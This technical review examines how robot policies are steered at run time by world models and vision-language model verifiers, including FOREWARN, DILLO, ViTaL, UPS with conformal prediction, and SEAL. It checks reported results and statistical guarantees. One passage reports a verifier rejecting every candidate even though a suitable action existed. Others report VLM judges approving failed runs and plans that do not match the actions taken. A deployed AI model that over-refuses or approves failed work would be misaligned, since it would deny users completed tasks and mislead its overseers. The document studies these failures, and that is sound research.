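Two comparison systems use FOREWARN's world model without its narrations. One is a small classifier that predicts success or failure from the latent states. People labelled its training examples under the first instruction. The other is a VLM trained to name the successful candidates directly. A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the task in the way the instruction specifies.

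| Method | Cup, first | Bag, first | Fork, first | Cup, new | Bag, new | Fork, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Success classifier | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| VLM without narrations | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| VLM with actions as text | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

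Under the first instruction, the classifier did exactly as well as FOREWARN. If the criterion for success never changed, there would be little reason to use an 11-billion-parameter model. Under the new instructions, the classifier made the robot do worse than it did with no steering. On the cup task, the robot never succeeded with the classifier, although it succeeded half the time without steering.

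This is because selection concentrates the robot's behaviour on whatever the verifier selects. The unsteered policy sometimes grasps the handle and sometimes the rim, so it is sometimes right whichever the user wants. A classifier that has learned to favour the handle filters out the rim grasps, which are the safe ones when the handle is oily.

The same effect can be calculated from how often a verifier approves good and bad candidates. If it approves a share h of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, then for an approved candidate

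odds of being good = (odds before judging) × h / f

Steering helps if h is greater than f and hurts if it is smaller. Wu and colleagues measured both in a separate test, where each system had to approve or reject single motions. With the oily handle, the classifier approved 10% of the good motions and 90% of the bad ones. Since the unsteered policy succeeded 50% of the time, these rates give odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% success rate, with steering. FOREWARN approved 70% of the good motions and 20% of the bad ones, which gives a 78% success rate. These estimates are close to the observed 0% and 80%, even though choosing among six candidates is a somewhat different task from judging one.

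A classifier that is wrong 90% of the time must still be distinguishing between the two grasps. It predicts the outcome well enough but judges it by the wrong standard. This error is hard to notice in advance because testing the classifier under the old instruction would not have revealed it. Averaged over the cup and bag tasks, the classifier's accuracy as a monitor fell from 0.85 to 0.23 when the instructions changed, while FOREWARN's fell from 0.83 to 0.75.

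The VLM without narrations had the same problem. It received the same predicted states and the new instruction as text, but did no better than the unsteered policy on any task and did worse on the cup. Training it to identify successful candidates by number seems to have turned it into another fixed classifier. FOREWARN trains the VLM to describe what happens and relies on its existing general knowledge, such as that oily handles are slippery, to judge the outcome.

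The small number of trials makes these results uncertain. Wu and colleagues report 20 trials per method, but every success rate is a multiple of 0.1, and the printed errors match the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for n = 10. With ten trials, 0.80 against 0.50 would mean eight successes against five, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger when the tasks are combined. Under the new instructions, the totals would be 21 successes out of 30 for FOREWARN, 12 for no steering and 3 for the classifier. If the classifier and the unsteered policy were equally good, a gap as large as theirs would appear only about 1.5% of the time.

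The new instructions were also limited in their novelty, since each one reversed a preference between behaviours that the training narrations already described, such as a handle grasp and a rim grasp. If an instruction depended on something that nobody had annotated, such as how close the arm passes to a candle, the narrations might omit it and the VLM would have no basis for judging it. The user mentioned the oil, which FOREWARN did not detect, and the VLM worked out what it implied.

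### Where FOREWARN can fail

FOREWARN predicts only one future for each candidate. DreamerV3 can represent uncertainty, but Wu and colleagues use the mean of its prediction at each step. Suppose that one motion always lifts a cup cleanly, and another does so nine times in ten but otherwise spills hot coffee. Their most likely outcomes are the same, so FOREWARN has no basis for choosing the safer one. The expectation in the original steering formula would have captured the difference.

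The world model can also predict the wrong outcome. On the project page, Wu and colleagues show a case in which it predicted that the robot would lift the cup by its handle, but the real arm knocked the cup over. The VLM receives only the predicted states, so it cannot catch such an error even when it describes them correctly. In a test of the individual components, the world model was right for 78% of motions and the narrations for 80%, while the VLM's reasoning about success or failure was right 93% of the time under the first instructions and 88% under the new ones. Wu and colleagues identify the world model as the main source of failures and attribute its errors partly to the small amount of training data. The world model also works from images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which show little detail about where a finger touches a cup.

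Each decision takes 3.7 seconds: 0.1 to predict the outcomes, 1.3 to describe them in words and 2.3 to choose among them. The chosen plan of 64 actions lasts about 4.3 seconds at 15 actions a second, so the arm waits nearly as long as it moves. Because the robot doesn't recheck the plan while executing it, FOREWARN cannot respond if the cup starts to slip halfway through.

FOREWARN executes one of its six candidates even when all of them are bad, as plain best-of-N selection does. Its verifier can also be overconfident. Later work tries to address both problems by letting the VLM ask a person for help.

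### Describing outcomes without simulating them

Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026), in *Describe-Then-Act*, question whether a robot needs a world model for this at all. A policy network already compresses its observations into an internal vector before it chooses an action. That vector should retain what matters for the task, such as where the object is and how far away the gripper is. Their hypothesis is that this vector z and the planned actions a are together about as informative about the outcome y as the full sequence of observations while the robot acts:

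I(o(t), …, o(t+k); y) ≈ I((z(t), a); y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Their system, DILLO, learns from a VLM that has information the robot will not have at run time: images of what happened after each action chunk, the exact positions of the gripper and objects, and whether the chunk led to success. This teacher model writes a description and a verdict, which is negative if the robot stalls, moves erratically or makes the task harder to complete. A language model with 1 or 4 billion parameters then learns to produce the same description and verdict without images, using only the task text, the policy's internal vector and the planned actions. To include near misses as well as obvious failures, Pappa and colleagues collected data from policies that succeeded about 20%, 50% and 80% of the time.

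While the robot runs, DILLO judges five candidates at once and selects one with a positive verdict. Averaged over five LIBERO suites, this raised success from 74.7% to 78.0% with the smaller model and 78.9% with the larger one. Gains were larger on some tasks in MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. On a football task, the larger model raised success from 65% to 80%, but this was only three more successes in 20 episodes. The reported average gain of 9.3 percentage points matches the average obtained by taking the better model's result on each task and leaving out the LIBERO-90 suite. Averaged over all eight tasks and suites, the larger model gained 7.0 points and the smaller one 4.0.

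Rejecting candidate actions can lower success, as results on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90 show. The unsteered policy succeeded in 71.4% of episodes, compared with 68.6% and 70.5% for the two versions of DILLO. In a further test, moderate filtering raised overall success by 1.7 points, mostly through gains on tasks that were hard for the policy. Stricter filtering lowered success by 4.4 points because it rejected too many good actions.

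Writing the description helped even when only the verdict affected the robot. When Pappa and colleagues trained versions that gave a verdict alone, average success on LIBERO fell to 75.1% for the smaller model and 72.2% for the larger, which is worse than no steering. A small network trained to predict the verdict from the same inputs reached 74.2%. These results support FOREWARN's use of language, but for a different reason. FOREWARN's narration lets the VLM apply a new instruction, while learning to describe the outcome makes DILLO's verdict more reliable. DILLO's verdict still follows the standard its teacher used, though, and Pappa and colleagues did not test it with a reversed criterion such as the oily handle.

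DILLO takes 0.26 seconds per decision with the smaller model and 0.38 with the larger, on a less powerful graphics card than FOREWARN's. Most of the speed-up over FOREWARN must come from using a smaller language model and dropping the second query, because FOREWARN's world model needs only 0.1 seconds and passes its latent states to the VLM without generating images. Pappa and colleagues instead attribute the speed-up to avoiding visual simulation.

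The evidence for the hypothesis itself is mixed. One test measured how accurately a model described the direction the gripper and object moved. A 4-billion-parameter VLM was given the true future observation and only three examples in its prompt, with no additional training, and it beat the larger DILLO on seven of eight tasks and suites. The true future observation evidently contains useful information that DILLO does not recover from the policy's vector.

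Pappa and colleagues also conclude that DILLO's verdicts are a more reliable safety signal than human inspection. On 60 LIBERO episodes, DILLO's verdicts matched the reference labels 72.1% of the time and human annotators' matched 69.5%, a difference of one or two episodes. The reference labels also come from the teacher model that DILLO was trained to imitate, so the low human agreement may mean that the labels are unreliable.

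When DILLO rejects all five candidates, the robot still executes one of them so that the control loop never stalls. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, November 2026) has the same weakness. It reverses the usual roles by having a VLM propose plans for moving blocks while a latent world model and a trained, non-VLM critic check them. If no plan passes within a fixed number of attempts, the robot carries out an unverified one. This happened for 38% of plans when an older world model replaced the system's own. In those tests, the unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time and the verified ones 59%, so the critic's approval did not predict success.

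With Eze and Crick's own world model, every executed plan passed the check, and the robot succeeded in 83.3% of 60 episodes, compared with 53.3% when it followed the VLM's first plan. Checking the plans can explain at most four of the 18 additional successes, because the VLM's first plan was already correct in 93% of episodes. The rest come from fewer failed grasps and placements, although both systems used the same movement skills. Eze and Crick also report that planning took 24 seconds per call, compared with 3.4 seconds for the VLM alone.

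### Adding touch

Cameras cannot show how hard a gripper is squeezing. A robot that holds a full dropper gently may look the same as one that is about to squirt the liquid onto the table. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the first author of FOREWARN, adds a touch sensor. The sensor is a soft pad on one fingertip, with a camera behind it that records how the pad deforms. The system, ViTaL, uses vision to select a behaviour and touch to adjust how the robot carries it out.

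The world model in ViTaL predicts both camera images and tactile readings from the fingertip. The base policy supplies ten candidate sequences of 16 actions each. Robometer, a reward model built on a 4-billion-parameter VLM, scores an image of each predicted outcome against the instruction, for example "transfer the liquid to the yellow cup". ViTaL uses these scores to select the overall motion.

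The touch stage then edits the first eight actions of that motion. It adds some noise to them and has the diffusion policy remove it in four steps, while a gradient pushes the result towards a higher touch score:

R_touch = cos( ẑ_touch, E_text("grasp lightly") )

Separate encoders turn the predicted touch state and a short phrase into comparable vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. This scoring method does not use a VLM. Starting from a partly noised version of the selected motion keeps the edit small, so the robot should still go to the right cup.

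Wu, Si and colleagues tested ViTaL on a real robot arm in three tasks: wiping marks of a given colour off a whiteboard, moving liquid with a dropper, and inserting a peg into a hole with about 1 millimetre of clearance. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task for a policy that receives only camera images and one that also receives touch data.

| Task | Images only, unsteered | Images only, ViTaL | Images and touch, unsteered | Images and touch, ViTaL |
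|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 30% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Dropper | 30% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Peg | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The image-only policy gains an average of 48 percentage points in these figures, slightly less than the 51 in the paper's summary. Touch data might have provided part of the gain without steering, since adding it to the policy raised success from 30% to 70% with the dropper and from 40% to 60% with the peg. After steering, however, the image-only policy did better on two of the three tasks. Wu, Si and colleagues suggest that the extra input sometimes made the policy overfit and produce a narrower range of motions, which leaves a verifier less to choose from.

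Neither vision nor touch was enough alone. With vision-only steering, the robot pressed too lightly on the right part of the whiteboard, or reached the right cup but squeezed the dropper too hard and spilled. With touch-only steering, it could press firmly but on the wrong marks. ViTaL outperformed both by at least 33 percentage points.

Adding the two scores and choosing the candidate with the highest total did not solve the problem either. ViTaL beat this simpler method by at least 20 points on every task. The cameras take time to show which cup the robot is heading for, while a change in grip force matters immediately, so a single score over one time span suits neither. The two-stage method took 0.47 seconds per decision, about 0.04 seconds more than adding the scores.

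Both judges make frequent mistakes. When people had rated two runs differently, the visual judge ranked the runs' predicted outcomes in the same order as people did 85% of the time, and the touch judge did so 82% of the time. The visual judge did worst on the peg task, at 72.5%, probably because Robometer has trouble telling left from right.

The robot succeeded in the dropper task only if it did not spill, so the experiment measured one kind of physical harm that a check of the dropper's final position would miss. But ViTaL does not enforce a force limit. Its touch score measures only how closely a predicted contact resembles a phrase such as "grasp lightly", and "lightly" may mean something different for a rubber dropper than for a thin glass.

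## Letting the VLM ask for help when it is unsure (UPS)

If a user tells a robot to put a cup in a bin, and the table holds one bin for clean dishes and one for dirty dishes, FOREWARN would choose a bin without asking. It would also go ahead if the user named a bin that none of the base policy's candidate motions reached. Asking which bin the user meant would solve the first problem, but in the second the base policy has no suitable motion, so someone has to take over the arm.

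*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) introduces Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering (UPS) to tell these situations apart. UPS predicts and narrates outcomes much as FOREWARN does, but gives the VLM a "none of the above" option. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets how confident the VLM must be before the robot moves.

### Overconfidence and agreement bias

Adding an option does little if the VLM seldom chooses it. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos and added "None of the above". On one benchmark, seven of eleven models chose the new option less than 20% of the time. On a second, even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked a wrong answer for about 40% of the questions. The models were nearly as confident in these wrong answers as they had been in the right ones. With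 neither the extra option nor any hint, as in the original FOREWARN, no model noticed the missing answer more than 2.4% of the time.

Showing the models more frames of each video made them better at the original questions but worse at noticing that the answer was missing. More detailed predictions of a robot's motion might therefore not solve the problem. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar result for still images, where some models rarely chose "Unknown" even when the researchers severely degraded the image.

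VLMs are also too lenient when they judge a single attempt. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They measured it on about 1,300 runs by software agents that used websites and desktop programs. GPT-4.1 Mini approved 96% of the successful runs but also 60% of the failed ones. GPT-5, the most accurate model tested, approved 22% of the failures. Taking a majority vote over several answers hardly helped, because approval was often the model's most likely answer to a failed run. Asking the models for reasoning didn't remove the bias either, because they wrote justifications for what the agent had done.

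As a remedy, Andrade and colleagues propose querying the VLM twice. The VLM first receives only the task and the starting screen, and describes what a good attempt would look like. It is then given that description and judges the actual attempt. This raised the share of failures caught from 40% to 65% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 78% to 87% for GPT-5.

Another experiment tested both verifiers on a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. The base policy completed both steps in 24% of runs. Adding the ordinary VLM verifier lowered this to 16%, although more runs completed at least one step, so a lenient verifier can evidently be worse than none. The two-query verifier raised the rate of completing both steps to 32%.

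### Act, ask or request a correction

UPS samples ten candidates, merges those with the same narration and adds "none of the above" to the list. The VLM gives each option a probability, and UPS keeps the options whose probability reaches a threshold. The options that remain are called the prediction set, and they determine what the robot does:

- If the set contains one motion and nothing else, the robot executes it.
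- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. The VLM rewrites the instruction to include the answer and judges the options again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its motion physically.

Other systems also ask questions before acting. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a VLA that asks questions when told "Give me the mug" if it sees several mugs. But the VLA switches only between dialogue and execution, so it has no separate response for a request that it understands but cannot carry out.

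### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives the threshold from cases where the right answers are known. Picking a number that sounds cautious, such as 80%, would be unreliable because answers to which a VLM assigns 80% confidence may be right much less often than that.

The developer first collects N calibration cases, and a person marks every acceptable option in each. Each case then receives a nonconformity score:

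κ = 1 − (the lowest probability that the VLM gave to any acceptable option)

A high score means that the VLM almost dismissed an option it should have kept. The developer chooses a tolerated error rate ε, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

⌈(N + 1) · (1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the quantile q̂. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

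Yuan and colleagues used 80 calibration sequences and aimed for 85%, so ε = 0.15. Since 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, they needed the 69th smallest score. If that score were 0.70, for example, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.30. A score of 0.70 is realistic because nearly all the ambiguous sequences in their calibration data scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the 80 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 69 is 69/81, or 85.2%. Whenever it is, every acceptable option has a probability of at least 1 − q̂ and stays in the set. Therefore

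P(the prediction set contains every acceptable option) ≥ 1 − ε

This argument doesn't require the VLM's probabilities to be accurate. If the VLM often gives acceptable options a low probability, the calibration scores are high and the threshold is low. More options then pass the threshold, so the robot asks more questions.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the three responses with a robot that inserts a block into a tabletop. One of its candidates fails, one reaches the back left hole and one reaches the back right hole. With a threshold of 0.30, their probabilities give these results:

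| Request | Failed insertion | Back left | Back right | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the hole in the back left corner" | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
| "my dominant-hand side hole" | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask left or right |
| "the front left hole" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request a correction |

A simpler rule would add options from most to least probable until their probabilities total at least 85%. For the first request, the best option has a probability of only 83%, so this rule would add the back right hole and make the robot ask a needless question.

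A task usually needs several verdicts, for example one before grasping the cup and another before placing it. The second verdict depends on what the robot did after the first, so the two are not independent cases. UPS therefore treats the whole task as one case and gives it the highest (worst) score of any step. If the right grasp has a probability of 0.90 and the two acceptable placements have 0.55 and 0.35, the lowest probability sets the task's score, which is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

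### KnowNo, the origin of the method

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced this use of conformal prediction in a method called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps as text, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The robot asks for help whenever conformal prediction leaves more than one option.

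KnowNo scores a case by its most probable acceptable option, which would give 0.45 in the cup example above. It therefore guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable option. UPS uses the least probable acceptable option, so that all acceptable options stay in the set and the user chooses among them. This stricter requirement generally means a lower threshold and more questions.

In a real kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo reached a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% without help, and needed help in 67% of trials. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards certain answer letters, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%. When the underlying model is poor, conformal prediction maintains the success rate by having the robot ask for help more often.

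The robot had a correct plan in 87% of the kitchen trials but completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can execute the plan it chooses. UPS relaxes this assumption, because its options describe what the base policy's own candidates are predicted to do.

### Inferring what the user might mean

Conformal prediction can compensate for bad probabilities only by making the robot ask more, so Yuan and colleagues try to improve the probabilities first. Their "Bayesian intent" method has the VLM list what the user might want, estimate how likely each intent θ is, and then judge the options separately for each intent:

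P(option | instruction) = Σ P(option | θ) · P(θ | instruction)

The sum runs over all the listed intents. Suppose that every candidate puts the block in the right-hand hole and the user asks for the hole on their dominant-hand side. If asked directly, the VLM strongly favours the right-hand hole because no candidate uses another. The factorisation makes it first account for the possibility that the user is left-handed. If it gives right-handed a probability of 0.6 and left-handed 0.4 (invented numbers), and the matching option gets 0.95 under each intent, then "right hole" gets 0.59 and "none of the above" gets 0.41. Both exceed a threshold of 0.30, so the robot asks for help.

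The result depends on how the VLM estimates the user's intent. Only about one person in ten is left-handed. If the VLM used that figure, "none of the above" would get 0.14 and the robot would go ahead, which would be wrong for every left-handed user.

Like the two-query verifier of Andrade and colleagues, this method has the VLM work out what is wanted separately from judging the available options. In simulation and on two real tasks, it gave the best balance between keeping acceptable options and avoiding needless questions. The VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote its probabilities as numbers. Yuan and colleagues also tried using the model's internal probabilities for the answer letters, but these were biased towards certain letters and worked less well.

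Step-by-step reasoning did worse. The VLM first wrote whether the instruction was ambiguous and why, then scored the options in light of that answer. It found ambiguity so readily that the robot often asked a question in nearly every case, even though the prompt warned against overthinking. This is probably because a yes-or-no verdict counts a far-fetched reading the same as a plausible one, while the factorisation gives the far-fetched reading little weight.

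Other studies have found different effects of reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that it makes VLMs overconfident, in tests where the prompt states that exactly one option is correct. When Wang, Lin and colleagues had models check each option against the video, one model chose "None of the above" 48% of the time, up from 17%. These results may be compatible, since a model could become more confident in an answer it has to defend, yet find problems when it has to look for them, whether or not they matter.

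### Success on clear and ambiguous instructions

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. They also tested it on a simulated arm that placed a nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials. The base policy ran without steering, and the version of FOREWARN in these tests also had a "none of the above" option.

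| Task and instruction | Base policy | FOREWARN | UPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% |
| Cup, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Nut (simulated), clear | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| Nut (simulated), ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| Block, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% |
| Block, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% |

UPS did about as well as FOREWARN on clear instructions, succeeding in 43 of 60 trials against FOREWARN's 42. On ambiguous instructions, it succeeded 35 times against 23. Part of this gain comes from having the user's answer, which FOREWARN never receives. A robot that always asked a question would also have that answer, so the value of calibration depends on how many needless questions it avoids.

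The paper's chart gives FOREWARN a 25% success rate on ambiguous simulated instructions, but this figure is doubtful because the appendix lists no successes there. According to the appendix, FOREWARN correctly asked for help in 25% of those trials, executed a wrong motion in 15%, and rejected every candidate in the other 60% although a suitable one existed. If that is right, its problem on this task was excessive caution, not the overconfidence that UPS was meant to fix.

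The appendix also shows what happened in the trials that did not succeed. These are the results for the cup:

| Instruction and method | Success | Correct request for help | Wrong execution | Needless request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, FOREWARN | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Clear, UPS | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ambiguous, FOREWARN | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Ambiguous, UPS | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |

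With ambiguous instructions, UPS cut wrong executions from eight of 20 trials to two. This reduction matters more for safety than the three additional successes, because in most of the remaining trials the robot asked for help when it would otherwise have done the wrong thing. In the simulated task, however, wrong executions with ambiguous instructions rose from 15% to 20%. These figures also do not distinguish a cup placed in the wrong bin from a cup that the robot knocked over.

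### Physical corrections and retraining

When UPS keeps only "none of the above", the robot picks one of the rejected candidates at random and asks a person to supervise the motion. If necessary, the person takes over the arm with a hand-held controller and then gives control back. The VLM has already judged this motion to be wrong, so the person has to be ready before it starts.

Yuan and colleagues compared how much human input this took with two older ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches every run and steps in whenever they choose. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and requests help when their actions disagree. Disagreement is a poor signal when a task has two good solutions, because the policies may differ without any being wrong.

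| Share of steps with human input | Cup | Block | Nut (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The measure somewhat understates the human effort that UPS requires, because it counts a question as one step, the same as a single moment of moving the arm by hand, although reading and answering a question takes longer. It also understates the effort that HG-DAgger requires, because it leaves out the time someone must spend watching the robot throughout.

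The corrections then serve as training data. A small additional network learns the difference between the person's action and the base policy's, and a classifier determines when to apply this correction. Half of the ten candidates use the correction and half come from the unchanged base policy, so the robot keeps its old skills. After retraining, success on clear and ambiguous instructions respectively reached 90% and 80% with the cup, 75% and 70% with the block, and 70% and 65% in simulation. Policies retrained on HG-DAgger's corrections did worse (50% and 55% with the cup, for example), but they ran without a verifier, so the comparison doesn't establish that UPS collects better corrections.

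On the cup task, retraining also ended the requests for help, while wrong executions rose from three to six in 40 trials. In simulation, wrong executions fell from six to four. These counts are too small to show a trend, but the cup results illustrate how a more capable policy can succeed more often and still make more mistakes without asking for help.

### Testing the guarantee

The guarantee concerns the prediction set, so correct requests for help count towards it. Including them, UPS did the right thing in 90% of cup trials and 80% of simulated trials before retraining. The second figure is below the 85% target, though 40 trials are too few to conclude much from the gap. Yuan and colleagues also cite the 85% average success rate in the cup trials after retraining as support for their theorem, but the theorem does not cover task completion, and a robot that could do nothing and always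 asked for a correction would satisfy it.

The 85% is also an average over all cases. The guarantee could still hold if 10% of requests involved a hazard and the VLM misjudged all of them, provided it did well on the rest. The calibration data contained few cases where the policy was incapable. For the cup, the policy offered no correct grasp for two of the 40 clear instructions and no correct placement for ten of them.

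The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so a single set of 80 sequences may produce a threshold that is too strict. Under Ren and colleagues' formula, a developer who uses the 69th smallest of 80 scores can be 99% confident of only about 75% coverage. To be that confident of 85%, the developer would have to use the 76th smallest score and accept more questions from the robot. KnowNo used 400 calibration examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

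New cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. The design of the real cup experiment almost ensured this, because Yuan and colleagues drew the test and calibration instructions from the same list. Half of those instructions were ambiguous. Two acceptable options cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so every ambiguous case scores at least 0.5, and having so many of them pushes the threshold down strongly. If the calibration set contained only clear instructions, the threshold might be 0.80. A request with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.39 would then leave an empty set, which none of the three responses covers. The guarantee also does not strictly extend to the second verdict after a question, because the VLM has rewritten the instruction by then.

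The assumption most likely to fail on a real robot is that the narrations are true, since the world model's wrong predictions were the main cause of FOREWARN's failures. Even if the narrations misled the VLM in only 10% of cases, the guaranteed rate of correct behaviour would drop from 85% to 75%, because in the worst case these errors would all fall in cases that would otherwise have gone right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave the world model's uncertainty to future work.

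One way round this is to calibrate on whether the whole task succeeds. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, do so in R2-VLA, which has no VLM judge. A small network attached to a VLA estimates how far its next action will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for the expert's action when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks at each of K possible settings and count the failures F. A setting passes if

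P(B ≤ F) ≤ δ / K

where B is the number of failures to expect in that many runs if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit, and δ is the accepted risk of approving any bad setting. For example, with 100 runs, a limit of 10% failures, ten settings and δ = 0.1, a setting with three failures passes and one with four does not. Among the settings that pass, the robot uses the one that asks least often.

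This procedure accounts for every source of failure, including bad predictions and clumsy execution. On four LIBERO suites with three VLAs, it raised average success by 9 to 11 percentage points over the same method without expert help, and it met the target in most settings. But each setting has to be tested on the same starting scenes, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a real arm. The procedure also controls only failures as LIBERO defines them, so a robot that completes a task unsafely still counts as successful.

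## Checking actions against the robot's own written plan (SEAL)

FOREWARN and UPS compare predicted outcomes with the user's instruction, and this comparison is harder when the instruction covers several steps. If a robot is told to "put both the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket", the basket is still empty after the first grasp, and the verifier must judge whether that grasp was progress. A reasoning VLA makes this easier because it writes the next step in words before it generates motion. A verifier can then check each stretch of motion against a short sentence such as "pick up the alphabet soup".

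*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system developed at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University that uses an off-the-shelf VLM to check a robot's actions against its written plan. SEAL makes the robot more likely to carry out the plan, which helps only if the plan is right.

### A correct plan and the wrong motion

Wu, Li and colleagues trained π0 to alternate between writing and acting. The policy outputs a marker that determines whether text or actions come next. The text lists all the steps of the task, the steps already completed and the current step. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training examples by dividing demonstration videos into steps, and the researchers checked its annotations by hand.

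Given an observation o and an instruction ℓ, the policy first generates a plan step p and then the actions a (it also receives its previous plan, which the formula leaves out):

P(p, a | o, ℓ) = P(p | o, ℓ) · P(a | p, o, ℓ)

Even when p is correct, the policy's actions also depend on the image and the instruction, and it learned them from demonstrations that paired certain objects. In one example, the written plan is to pick up the soup, but the gripper takes the cream cheese. The project page for *Do What You Say* suggests this happens because one training task paired the butter with the cream cheese, while another had the soup on its own.

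A chain of thought is text that a model writes before answering or acting. Wu, Li and colleagues define the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between the outcome the plan describes and the outcome the actions produce. When they trained and tested the policy on the same ten tasks, its plans were always right, and most failures came from the motion.

In research on language models, "faithful" usually means that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which differs from SEAL's sense. A policy could ignore its plan entirely and still show no gap in SEAL's sense if its learned behaviour led to the same result. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore call agreement between plan and action necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures something closer to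 the language-model sense by making a VLA act after only part of its reasoning and recording how much the action changes.

### Sampling, simulating and checking

Each time the policy writes a new plan step, SEAL samples ten action sequences for that step. A sequence ends when the policy outputs the marker that switches it back to writing, so the sequences differ in length. The policy needs new camera images to continue each sequence, so SEAL runs each one in its own copy of the simulator.

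When a sequence ends, GPT-4o receives the first image of the episode, the final images from the main and wrist cameras, and the sentence for the current step. The prompt has it locate the target object, check whether the gripper holds it or whether it has reached its destination, and answer yes or no. Prompting for this reasoning gave more accurate answers than asking for the answer directly.

SEAL thus uses the steering formula from FOREWARN with the plan step in place of the user's instruction. Since the score is only 0 or 1, several candidates may tie for the best match. To save time, SEAL executes the first candidate that the VLM approves, without waiting for the others. If the VLM rejects all ten, they also tie, and SEAL cannot use the scores to choose among them.

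### Familiar tasks and new combinations

Wu, Li and colleagues trained policies on three datasets: the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, the same tasks plus others that involve putting things in a basket, and the full LIBERO-100 suite, which consists of LIBERO-Long and 90 other tasks. They tested each policy on LIBERO-Long and on new combinations of skills it had been trained on separately, with 50 trials per task.

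Experiments compared SEAL with three other systems. The first was ordinary π0, which writes no plan. The second, V-GPS, samples action chunks from π0 and executes the one rated highest by a learned value function, which is not a VLM. The third was the reasoning VLA without SEAL's checks. The table gives average success rates, calculated here from the results for individual tasks.

| Test tasks | Training data | π0 | V-GPS | Reasoning VLA | SEAL |
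|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (10) | LIBERO-Long | 88% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| Familiar (10) | With basket tasks | 85% | 89% | 86% | 94% |
| Familiar (10) | LIBERO-100 | 85% | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| New combinations (2) | LIBERO-Long | 14% | 17% | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations (9) | With basket tasks | 11% | 13% | 23% | 26% |
| New combinations (13) | LIBERO-100 | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

On familiar tasks, SEAL scored about 6 to 8 percentage points higher than the same policy without checks. Wu, Li and colleagues report a gain of 8%, which matches their printed averages for the two larger datasets. However, a few of those averages differ by two or three points from the averages of the individual task results.

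SEAL's headline gain of up to 15% over prior work is the difference on new combinations between 53% with checking and 38% for the reasoning VLA without it. Ordinary π0 reached only 16%, so training the policy to write plans added more (22 points) than checking its actions against them (15 points).

V-GPS did no better than π0 on these combinations, and its value function sometimes indicated progress when the robot was making none. FOREWARN's success classifier failed in a similar way when the instructions changed. But this comparison doesn't establish that a VLM is the better judge, because GPT-4o saw images of the true outcome from the simulator, while the value function had to rate each chunk before its outcome was known. V-GPS also used a policy that writes no plans.

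Checking helped more with larger training sets. The test tasks also changed between datasets, so the fairest comparison uses the nine combinations that the two larger datasets share. On these, SEAL raised the success rate by 3 percentage points with the basket data and by 17 with the LIBERO-100 data. With the smallest dataset, it succeeded in 16 of 100 trials, compared with 18 without checks.

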